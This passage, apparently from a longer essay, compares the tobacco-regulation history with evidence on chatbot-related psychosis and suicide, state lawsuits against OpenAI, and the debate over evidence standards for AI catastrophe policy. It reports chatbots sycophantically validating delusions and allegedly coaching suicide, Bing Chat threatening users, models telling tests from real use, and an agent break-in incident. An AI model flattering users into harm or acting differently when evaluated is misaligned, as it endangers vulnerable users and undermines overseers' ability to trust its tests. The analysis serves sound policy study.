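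The FDA claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled five to four in 2000 that Congress had never granted it. Congress granted it in June 2009, when it passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. The Act let the agency set standards for what cigarettes contain, required approval for new products and banned most flavours, though not menthol, by far the most popular. It also let states restrict where and when companies advertise cigarettes, loosening the pre-emption of 1969. But the agency may not ban cigarettes or cut their nicotine to zero.

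Congress cited Kessler's findings in the text of the Act, so the exposure of the industry's conduct clearly played some part in its passage. The Democrats' large majorities and the support of Philip Morris also helped. Philip Morris's rivals complained that advertising limits would protect the company with the best-known brand.

### Lives saved and lives lost

The best-known estimate is that tobacco control prevented nearly 8 million early deaths in the United States between 1964 and 2014, which the CDC reported in *50th Anniversary of the First Surgeon General's Report on Smoking and Health* (2014). Researchers produce such figures by estimating how many people would have smoked if the trends before 1964 had continued, and comparing the resulting deaths with the actual number. That projection is a guess, because some people would have quit anyway as the science became known. The estimate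 therefore includes the effect of everything that discouraged smoking after 1964, such as news reports as well as laws.

Other estimates are smaller but cover less. *Temporal Trends in Lung Cancer Mortality Across 48 Countries* counts about 920,000 American lung cancer deaths avoided since the death rates peaked, about nine in ten of them among men. *Estimating Benefits of Past, Current, and Future Reductions in Smoking Rates* (van Meijgaard and Fielding, 2012) credits tobacco control with up to 14 percent of the gain in American life expectancy since 1960.

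*The US SimSmoke tobacco control policy model* estimates that policies adopted after 1993 prevented about 436,000 deaths by 2017, and projects that they will prevent 7.5 million by 2067. Only about 6 percent of the projected benefit had therefore arrived in the first 24 years, as one would expect given the long latency of smoking-related disease.

Nobody seems to have produced an equally careful estimate of how many deaths the delay caused, which depends on what the government of the time would have done and how smokers would have responded. Americans smoked about 3.3 trillion cigarettes from 1957 to 1963. If an official report in 1957 had cut this by 5 percent, as the 1964 report did in its first year, they would have smoked about 165 billion fewer. Epidemiologists often estimate about one death per million cigarettes, which implies roughly 165,000 fewer deaths. The number would range from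 almost none, if smokers had ignored the report, to far more than that, if they had responded more strongly.

### Which trigger mattered most?

Akiba and Kinjo trace the worldwide spread of smoking bans to Hirayama's paper. Ong and Glantz, more cautiously, credit the official reports that followed it with helping cities pass their laws. Both pairs may be biased, since they admire Hirayama and Glantz was a leading campaigner, but the industry also treated the issue as important. It spent heavily on fighting the evidence about second-hand smoke, because bans also make it easier for smokers to quit.

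The leaked papers mattered most in court. Mississippi's lawyers were preparing their case before the papers became public, so the leak did not start the litigation. But the companies probably would not have paid over $200 billion if all the internal evidence had stayed private. Most people already believed by then that cigarettes were dangerous, but the papers changed what the public and juries thought of the companies.

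Neither trigger can explain the whole fall in smoking. Cigarette consumption per adult fell by 27 percent between 1980 and 1990, before the federal assessment of second-hand smoke, the leak and the settlement. Higher prices, the social effect of having fewer smokers around and decades of health warnings probably caused much of this decline. The decline also made the later laws easier to pass, because a politician in 2009 had far fewer smokers to offend than Crossman had in 1968.

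## Chatbots and users in crisis: the AI harm most like smoking

Mississippi sued the tobacco companies in 1994, 44 years after the first large studies of smoking and lung cancer. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, about three and a half years after the company released its chatbot, ChatGPT. Nobody had yet published comparable studies of the harms Florida alleged.

The claim is that chatbots contribute to some users becoming suicidal, deluded or emotionally dependent. Researchers could count such harm, unlike an AI catastrophe, but a chatbot could contribute to it in several ways. The expert interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) distinguishes a catalyst, which sets off psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) in someone with no history of it, from an amplifier, which worsens symptoms a person already has. The expert thinks a chatbot certainly could be a catalyst,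 but that this is very hard to prove.

### Case reports

Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) treated a 26-year-old woman who had come to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her chat logs showed it encouraging the belief and telling her she was not crazy. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* calls hers probably the first such case in a peer-reviewed journal. She had no history of psychosis, but she had been short of sleep and was taking prescription stimulants, either of which could have contributed.

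*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Shah and Morrin considered drugs the primary cause and the chatbot one factor.

The largest collection of cases comes from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe a chatbot has harmed them or someone close to them. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports to the group, about half from users and half from relatives, partners or friends. Clinicians judged that 102 reports described delusions and that the chatbot had validated the user's beliefs in 50 of these. Four reports described a death by suicide. About a third mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis.

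These reports describe the alleged harm but cannot show how common it is, because people whom chatbots had not harmed had no reason to write in. Nobody verified the accounts, and in 29 percent of cases the two clinicians who rated a report disagreed on whether it described delusions. Morrin and his colleagues say their findings are not evidence of prevalence or causation.

Other cases come from lawsuits. In November 2025 the Tech Justice Law Project (2025) and another legal group filed seven suits in California. They claimed that OpenAI had released its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings, and that ChatGPT had acted as a "suicide coach". Fortune (2025) reports that one plaintiff, Alan Brooks, a 48-year-old Canadian, says ChatGPT was a useful tool for two years and then drew him into delusions, although he had never been mentally ill. These allegations come from people seeking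 damages, but they may be true, and lawyers can demand documents that a psychiatrist never sees.

### Hospital records

Two research groups have searched medical records, so their evidence doesn't depend on people volunteering their stories. In Denmark, Søren Dinesen Østergaard's group searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for terms such as "ChatGPT", according to Aarhus University's *New research*. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the group found 181 notes about 126 patients, and that chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of them, 11 through worsened delusions. The search also found 32 cases of constructive use, such as relieving loneliness, according to Futurism.

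The second study, at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, covered 215,712 patients who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that the researchers linked psychosis to chatbot use in 28 patients (0.013 percent). The chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 64 percent of these cases and was rarely a catalyst. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI with no sign that they had used it.

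Of the 28 patients who had used chatbots, 24 came to the hospital after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The model was documented to be sycophantic, agreeing with and flattering users too readily. If cases had arrived at an even rate throughout the study, about 16 would have come after that date. The excess could mean that a sycophantic model did more harm or, more simply, that many more people were using chatbots by then and doctors had started asking about them.

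Both counts are probably too low, because chatbot use appears in a record only if the patient or a doctor brought it up. Neither study has a comparison group of patients who did not use chatbots, so neither can produce a relative risk.

### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, estimated that in a given week about 0.07 percent of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15 percent seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT.

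OpenAI reported about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% is 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether "AI psychosis" should be a separate diagnosis, makes the same calculation. OpenAI says the groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. Applying the shares to a later user count would also be a mistake, because OpenAI changed the model that month.

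The software that flags these conversations makes errors, and when a condition is rare, even a low error rate can make false alarms a large share of the flagged users. Suppose that 50 of every 100,000 users are psychotic or manic, and that the software catches 40 of them. If it also wrongly flags 3 in every 10,000 of the other users, it adds about 30 false alarms. It then flags 70 users in 100,000, or 0.07 percent, and three in seven of them are neither psychotic nor manic. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough of the real cases.

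Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT caused any of these crises. To judge that, we would also need to know how many similar people show the same signs in a week without using ChatGPT. The table uses three hypothetical values for that number.

| Similar non-users showing signs in a week | Difference among 800 million users |
|---|---|
| 0.035% | 280,000 extra cases |
| 0.07% | None |
| 0.10% | 240,000 fewer cases |

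The count of 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania doesn't show whether the chatbot causes half of these crises, causes none or prevents some. That would take a comparison with similar people who don't use the chatbot. The death rate Burney had for smokers was informative only because he also had one for men who had never smoked.

### Trials and longer studies

Some researchers have made comparisons, mostly of loneliness and well-being. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run jointly by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) tested Replika, a companion chatbot. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service where people talk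 to invented characters.

| Study | People | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT trial | 981, for four weeks | Text or voice, and different topics, assigned at random | Heavier users ended up lonelier and more dependent |
| Replika trial | 183, for three weeks | Replika or word games, assigned at random | No significant effect on social health or relationships |
| Character.AI survey | 1,182, of whom 439 answered again about a year later | Heavier users with lighter users | Sustained use went with slightly lower well-being |

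The ChatGPT trial's result on heavy use is weaker than the word "trial" suggests. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to type or talk, but participants decided how long to spend beyond the minimum of five minutes a day, so heavy users may have differed from light users in ways the initial questionnaires missed. On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and saw slightly less of other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so a change of season could explain both.

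The Replika trial did have such a group, and it found no overall difference. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it had a larger impact on their relationships, but the scale measured only the size of the impact, not whether it was helpful or harmful.

In the Character.AI survey, how much people used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their well-being a year later. The link to lower well-being was indirect, through continued heavy use, and small, at two or three hundredths of a standard deviation (a usual measure of how much people differ). Zhang and colleagues suggest that chatbots replace time with other people. But they measured later use, time with people and well-being in the same survey, so unhappiness could equally have come first. Only 37 percent of the original participants answered the second time.

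None of these studies could have detected the worst harms. At OpenAI's weekly rate of 0.07 percent, we would expect fewer than one person among 981 to show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Participants in the Replika trial chatted for about ten minutes a day for three weeks, while the median length of use in the Human Line reports was 12 months. A null result from such a trial is evidence that light use is fairly harmless for most people, but we can learn little from it about an isolated person who talks to a chatbot through the night.

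Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, examined 119 papers and found no randomised trials designed to test for harm. Such trials would often be unethical. Six of the seven papers on psychosis were purely conceptual. One study that followed people over time found that poor mental health predicted later problems with chatbot use, but not the other way round. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a group of experts, found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem.

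Early psychosis could quite reasonably lead someone to use a chatbot, whereas Fisher's suggestion that early cancer might cause smoking was far-fetched. A person sliding into psychosis sleeps badly, withdraws from friends and looks for explanations, and may well turn to a chatbot at that point. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) notes that earlier research had not ruled out that users' delusions would have developed in much the same way whatever the chatbot said. It is also harder to tell which came first when harm follows exposure within weeks.

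The evidence on chatbots and users in crisis is roughly where the evidence on smoking was in the 1930s. Doctors have striking cases and a plausible mechanism, but no good estimate of relative risk.

### The study that would settle it

The most useful study would follow a cohort of adults who were well at the start and compare later hospital admissions for psychosis and suicide attempts among heavy chatbot users, light users and non-users.

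The study would have to be large. Suppose that 30 in every 100,000 non-users enter hospital with a first psychosis each year and that heavy use doubles the rate. By the standard formula, the study would need about 78,000 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If heavy use raised the rate by only 50 percent, it would need about 260,000 in each group. A university would find it hard to study that many people, but the number is tiny for a company with 800 million weekly users.

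A cohort study would still be open to Fisher's objection, because vulnerable people may choose to use chatbots more. A company could avoid this problem by giving a safety update to a random half of users a few weeks before the rest. If crises fell first in that half, the older version was very probably contributing to them. Everyone would eventually get the safer version, and companies often release changes in stages already.

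OpenAI has the conversations and knows which version of the chatbot each person used, while hospitals have the diagnoses. Researchers at UCSF and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records. This could show whether the chatbot's replies or the patient's symptoms changed first, but a study of patients alone cannot show how much chatbots raise the risk. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI analysed individual data with participants' explicit consent, so a larger study linking users' conversations to hospital diagnoses seems feasible.

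A suicidal person's conversations are among the most private records, and a company that matched them to medical files without permission would deserve to be sued. If researchers ask for permission instead, the people who agree may differ from those who refuse, which was Berkson's objection to the smoking studies.

OpenAI has been more open than the cigarette companies were, since it published an unflattering estimate and helped run a trial whose results were partly unfavourable. But it decides what to measure, how to define it and whether anyone else can check the results.

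### Stories that alarm

In the smoking debate, people's own experience was mostly reassuring, whereas the stories people hear about chatbots are mostly alarming. Newspapers print transcripts that families find after a suicide, but they don't report on the millions of people who used a chatbot the same week without trouble. Statistics come later or not at all.

Alarming stories also mislead, because they could appear even if chatbots were harmless. The World Health Organization estimates that more than 700,000 people die by suicide each year. In October 2025, about a tenth of the world's population used ChatGPT weekly. At the average rate, about 70,000 of those users would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, so journalists could find a new case every day. Publicity also leads to more reports. Østergaard thinks that part of the increase he found in Danish records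 came from staff becoming more aware of chatbots.

However, alarming cases sometimes point to a real cause. Alton Ochsner suspected cigarettes after seeing a run of lung cancer patients, long before anyone had good statistics. A chatbot case can also reveal more about its cause than a lung cancer case. No doctor could look at a tumour and say that a cigarette had caused it, but a court can read what a chatbot told a user the night before he died. If the chatbot gave him instructions, most people would hold the company partly responsible without asking for a relative risk.

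A transcript cannot show what would have happened if the chatbot had replied differently. *The Dynamics of Delusion* points out that contradicting a delusion, the obvious alternative to encouraging it, often doesn't work.

Society acted too late on cigarettes because it trusted reassuring stories, but trusting alarming stories about chatbots may lead it to act quickly on the wrong thing. For example, it could push companies to make chatbots end any conversation that mentions suicide, which might leave some people with nobody to talk to at a bad moment. It may also focus on rare, dramatic harms, such as psychosis, and neglect a mild dependence that affects far more people.

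### Lawsuits and new laws

The lawsuits do not depend on the missing studies, because a state can sue a company under consumer-protection law for misleading customers. The state has to show that the company called its product safe without good reason, which is easier than showing how many people the product harmed.

Kentucky's suit against Character.AI in early 2026 was the first state action against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its complaint alleges that ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide, and seeks to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, according to Stan's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (2026). Florida also wants the court to declare ChatGPT's marketing and distribution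 a public nuisance and to stop OpenAI from collecting minors' data without parental consent, according to EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Eleven days after Florida sued, 42 states jointly demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy, user engagement and the treatment of minors, according to Harvey's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026).

On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits against OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states also say that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They accuse OpenAI of using sycophancy and imitating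 human emotion to make users dependent. A legal group that had already filed a dozen private suits filed four more the same day.

The states coordinated their eight suits, shared lawyers and used long identical passages, so the suits should not be counted as eight separate investigations. Fisher's objection to repeated studies applies to these lawsuits too.

These cases followed the model of social media litigation, which borrowed from the state tobacco suits of the 1990s. Stan reports verdicts worth $375 million against social media companies. In March 2026 Senator Ed Markey said that "Big Tech's Big Tobacco moment" had come, and in August Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reached a settlement with state attorneys general. Many of the October claims against OpenAI resemble those against Meta, including charges that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged and collected children's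 data without proper consent.

AI companies may be easier to sue than social media companies. Section 230, a 1996 law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's replies come from the company's own product, and according to Stan, courts have rejected Section 230 defences in chatbot cases. The personal-choice argument, which protected cigarette companies for decades, is also weaker when users are children or the company has told parents the product is safe.

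Laws have also come quickly. A New York law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025, three years after ChatGPT appeared. It requires companies to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements and lets anyone injured by a violation sue. It will also require companies to report each year how often they refer users to crisis services. Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy in August 2025.

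The New York and California laws are process regulation, which governs how a company works rather than what it may sell. They cost little, which makes them easier to justify on weak evidence. California's reports will add to the count of users in crisis but won't provide the missing comparison with people who don't use chatbots.

### OpenAI's answers

OpenAI called the situations in the November 2025 suits "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings. After the states sued in October 2026, it said it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, Bernard and Hendrix report.

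OpenAI gave a more substantial answer with the October 2025 estimates. It argued that distress exists in every society, so any product with enough users will have some who are in distress. This is correct, and it means that the 560,000 people cannot all be counted as victims. But the argument cannot show that ChatGPT is harmless, because it would be equally true of a product that made some of those people worse.

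OpenAI also said it had consulted more than 170 clinicians, added break reminders and made crisis hotlines easier to reach. It estimated that these changes cut replies that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 percent. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired replies. They agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so the standard is somewhat uncertain. These figures measure only the chatbot's replies, not its users' health, just as low tar readings measured only the cigarette.

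### Users whom chatbots help

Unlike cigarettes, chatbots may also improve some people's health. Some studies cited in the *International AI Safety Report* found that chatbots reduced loneliness. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI*, a guide for clinicians, describes possible benefits for depression and anxiety from programs built for therapy, such as Woebot and Wysa. Even *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper that warns of users drifting into delusion, acknowledges that many of the benefits are real.

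The objection is a strong one against treating chatbots exactly like cigarettes. Every cigarette a smoker gives up benefits their health, but a lonely person who gives up a chatbot may lose something useful. The risk from chatbots also seems to be concentrated in some groups. Østergaard advises particular caution for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and one of the Vanderbilt researchers suggests that psychiatrists ask patients how they use AI. Such targeted advice would have made little sense for smoking, which is dangerous for nearly everyone.

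But the evidence for benefits has the same weaknesses as the evidence for harm. It is preliminary, and results from a program built for therapy do not show that ChatGPT or Character.AI is good for people in distress. Governments require trials and warnings for medicines even though medicines help many people. Østergaard wants chatbots that offer therapy to meet the same standard.

A company can also change a chatbot far more easily than a tobacco company could change a cigarette. Sycophancy is a tendency in a particular model, and OpenAI could reduce it without taking the product away from anyone. Cigarette companies made a similar promise of a safer product with filters and "light" brands, and smokers who believed them continued to die from smoking. OpenAI's promise is more plausible, because a chatbot can be useful without agreeing with a user's delusions, but it should be judged the same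 way, by whether fewer users come to harm.

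## Warnings of AI catastrophe and the demand for evidence

OpenAI can count the users who seem to be in crisis and see whether the number falls after it changes ChatGPT. Nobody can judge a warning of AI catastrophe that way, because there are no cases to count. The argument over such warnings is mostly about what else qualifies as evidence and how much of it a government needs before acting.

### A one-sentence warning and a vetoed bill

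In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the methods behind modern AI, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No head of a cigarette company signed a comparable warning about cigarettes in the 1950s. But the statement gave no probability, date or mechanism, so readers learned that the signatories were worried and very little about why.

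In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly severe harm.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, writing that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him in an open letter that there was little scientific evidence of such harm from advanced models. Newsom also objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size, regardless of how people used them, but he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

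"Empirical evidence" could mean deaths that have already happened, or measurements that make future deaths seem likely. No law meant to prevent a first catastrophe could meet a standard that requires past deaths.

### The argument for a high standard

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects and disputes several calls like Newsom's. One is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by seventeen academics led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University. They argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence for a risk before committing heavily to a policy against it.

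Bommasani's group also wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. This resembles comparing smokers with non-smokers. If a would-be poisoner could find the same instructions in a library, a chatbot that repeats them adds little risk.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more radical objection in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024). They wrote that it is not meaningful to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks), because there are no past data for calibrating the estimate. A weather forecaster can check each month whether it rained on about 30 percent of the days for which she gave a 30 percent chance, but someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent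 has no comparable record to check.

Estimates of the risk differ widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent. The median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record of forecasting ordinary political and economic questions, put it at 0.38 percent. The two groups argued for months and hardly changed their estimates.

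Even the lower figure would justify extensive precautions if it were reliable, since 0.38 percent of eight billion people is about 30 million expected deaths. Sceptics object that this calculation multiplies a huge number by a guess. They argue that anyone can do the same with an invented disaster, and that a government that accepted the method would have no way to choose between competing warnings.

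### The argument against waiting

Casper and colleagues agree that policy needs evidence, but argue that waiting for it can reduce how much there will be, because AI companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to publish. For example, in February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes became hostile and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause.

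A company may also avoid creating evidence. Casper and his colleagues quote legal advice that warns businesses not to write about dangers in documents that an opponent could use in court. A Brown and Williamson lawyer gave similar advice in 1986. If no law requires a company to investigate and record a danger, ignorance may be its safest legal position, and a government that waits for the company's evidence may wait a long time.

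They cite tobacco, along with acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, as cases in which an industry called for more research to delay regulation. They also invite readers to guess the sources of three quotations, including one from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco and one from the Lofgren letter.

The similarity between the quotations proves little, because reasonable and unreasonable requests for evidence sound much the same. The doctor was speaking after seven cohort studies had linked smoking to early death, whereas Lofgren was writing about an event that had never occurred.

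The paper ends with S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regard a demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay". Green knew how his own industry had used such demands. But "always" is wrong even for tobacco, since people who wanted better evidence than the 1950 studies got it from the cohort studies by 1954.

Casper and his colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish process regulation, the kind found in New York's and California's chatbot laws, from substantive regulation, which limits what companies may do with AI, for example by forbidding the release of certain models. In the food industry, requiring nutrition labels is process regulation and banning an ingredient is substantive regulation. Casper and his colleagues accept that poor understanding of a risk can justify postponing substantive rules, but argue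 that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing information.

They list fifteen such measures, including registering advanced models with the government, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine, and the United States had fully adopted one, a government institute for AI safety.

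### The sceptics' replies

Casper and his colleagues complain that five of the seventeen academics in Bommasani's group, including a vice president at Meta, did not list their ties to AI companies. A note was later added to the article that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without specifying which. The complaint is fair, but Casper and his colleagues report no such ties for the other twelve. Nor do the ties settle whether the group's argument is right, just as Fisher's consulting fees did not settle whether his gene theory was true.

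The dispute is also among researchers, some of whom have worked together, rather than between scientists and an industry's hired experts. Bommasani, Kapoor and Casper all helped to write the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. Casper and his colleagues thank Bommasani for discussing their paper.

A stronger reply is that the historical cases are selected, since the warnings about tobacco, acid rain, ozone and climate change all proved right. By contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban saccharin in 1977 after it caused bladder tumours in rats. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead, then removed that requirement in 2000, after scientists had concluded that the tumours came from a process specific to rats.

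The saccharin case supports both sides. The warning was a false alarm, and a ban would have deprived people of a harmless product. But Congress did roughly what Casper and his colleagues recommend. It postponed the ban and adopted a cheap disclosure rule requiring a warning label, so the mistake did little harm, though the label took 23 years to remove.

Process rules can also do harm. Casper and his colleagues call the drawback of registering models practically negligible because it would only mean unnecessary paperwork for some companies. That is plausible for registration alone, but fifteen sets of documents would burden a small developer more than Google. A weak rule can also take the place of a better one, as the 1965 cigarette label did. Published tar figures did harm by reassuring smokers who should have quit.

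I think the sceptics' best reply is that ignorance alone cannot justify regulation, because we are ignorant about the distant effects of almost every new technology. Casper therefore needs a way to decide which technologies to regulate. A plausible mechanism and some early experimental evidence would be enough, which is less than proof but more than a worrying story.

### Five quiet years

The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is very weak evidence that the warnings are wrong. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent a year and each year is independent of the others. The probability of five years without one is 0.99 to the fifth power, or about 95 percent, compared with 100 percent if the risk is zero. Someone who began by thinking these two possibilities equally likely should, after five years without a catastrophe, still give the 1 percent risk a probability of about 49 percent.

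| Chance of catastrophe each year | Probability of five quiet years | Probability of a catastrophe within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 5% |
| 1% | 95% | 39% |
| 10% | 59% | 99% |
| 50% | 3% | Almost 100% |

Years without a catastrophe are strong evidence against the most extreme warnings, such as a 50 percent chance every year. They are little help in telling a 1 percent yearly risk from no risk, although over fifty years a 1 percent yearly risk would be among the worst dangers any government faces. At that rate, the chance of seeing no catastrophe would fall to one in twenty only after about 300 years.

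The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant. If the risk grows as AI becomes more capable, years without a catastrophe from weaker models are even less informative about stronger ones. But none of this is evidence that the risk is 1 percent, because five years without a catastrophe are just as compatible with a 1 percent yearly risk from any invented danger.

A cohort study avoids this problem because it observes many people at once. At the death rates Burney reported, one year of data on 100,000 smokers and 100,000 men who had never smoked would be enough to show a difference between the groups. Hammond and Horn's study followed men for a total of more than 600,000 person-years in under four calendar years, whereas five years of watching the whole world for a global catastrophe yields only five observations.

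### Evidence that can accumulate

Researchers can still study the steps that would have to come before a catastrophe. For example, an AI could help an amateur make a biological weapon only if it knew enough, and companies test for this. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

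Like the experiments with tar on mouse skin, these capability tests can show that an ingredient of the harm is present, but not that the harm will follow in ordinary life. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the evaluation gap, meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be. Tests can exaggerate what a model can do because real tasks are messier, and they can miss dangers because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

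Controlled trials provide more direct evidence. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based biology problems, some with AI and some with only the internet. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent. The one exception was a long-answer virology test, on which the two groups did about equally well.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this advantage carries over to a physical laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with safety filters off. Over eight weeks, without being taught any methods, the participants attempted tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence,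 using a kind of virus employed in gene therapy.

| Result | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The result is reassuring, but only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. By the standard formula, a study would need about 320 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6 percent. Hong and his colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 recorded stages of the procedures.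 Companies have since released far more capable models, and the trial did not test people who already had laboratory training. An official could reasonably conclude that AI gave beginners no dramatic help in the summer of 2025, but should want the trial repeated.

Near misses are another source of evidence. Casper and his colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986. The count of shuttle disasters was zero until then, but engineers had found damage to the booster seals after earlier flights. AI companies have also had incidents, such as the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Such events show that a particular failure is possible, but nobody knows how many to expect for each catastrophe.

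Forecasts can accumulate too, if the events happen soon enough to check. Participants in the 2022 tournament also estimated the probability that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters put it at about 2 percent and the AI specialists at about 9 percent, and AI systems did it in July 2025. Both groups were badly wrong, but the specialists, who were more worried about extinction, were somewhat less wrong. This is a modest reason to give the specialists more weight on the pace of AI, but someone can predict progress well and still misjudge whether AI will kill people.

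### The evidence dilemma

Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and more than 100 experts contributed to it, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries. The report attributes the evidence dilemma to AI changing quickly while evidence about its effects takes time to collect. It also warns that acting too early may entrench measures that don't work.

The dilemma is sharper for some risks than for others. The report describes the evidence on AI-generated media and cybersecurity as robust, but relies on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for dangers that depend on future capabilities. According to the report, AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. It makes no policy recommendations.

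British and American officials faced a similar dilemma about cigarettes in 1950, but they hardly faced one after the expert statements of 1957. Anyone who compares AI catastrophe with tobacco therefore needs to say which year they mean. The evidence on AI catastrophe is weaker than the evidence on cigarettes was in 1957, or even in 1950.

The word "dilemma" can also make the choice look starker than it is, because governments can adopt cheap rules that produce evidence and decide about expensive ones later, as California did.

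### California's second attempt

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three academics to lead a study of how the state should govern AI. Bommasani, who had called for a high standard of evidence in 2024, was one of the two lead writers of their final report, published in June 2025. Bommasani and colleagues count simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, along with harms that have already occurred. As an example, they write that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm.

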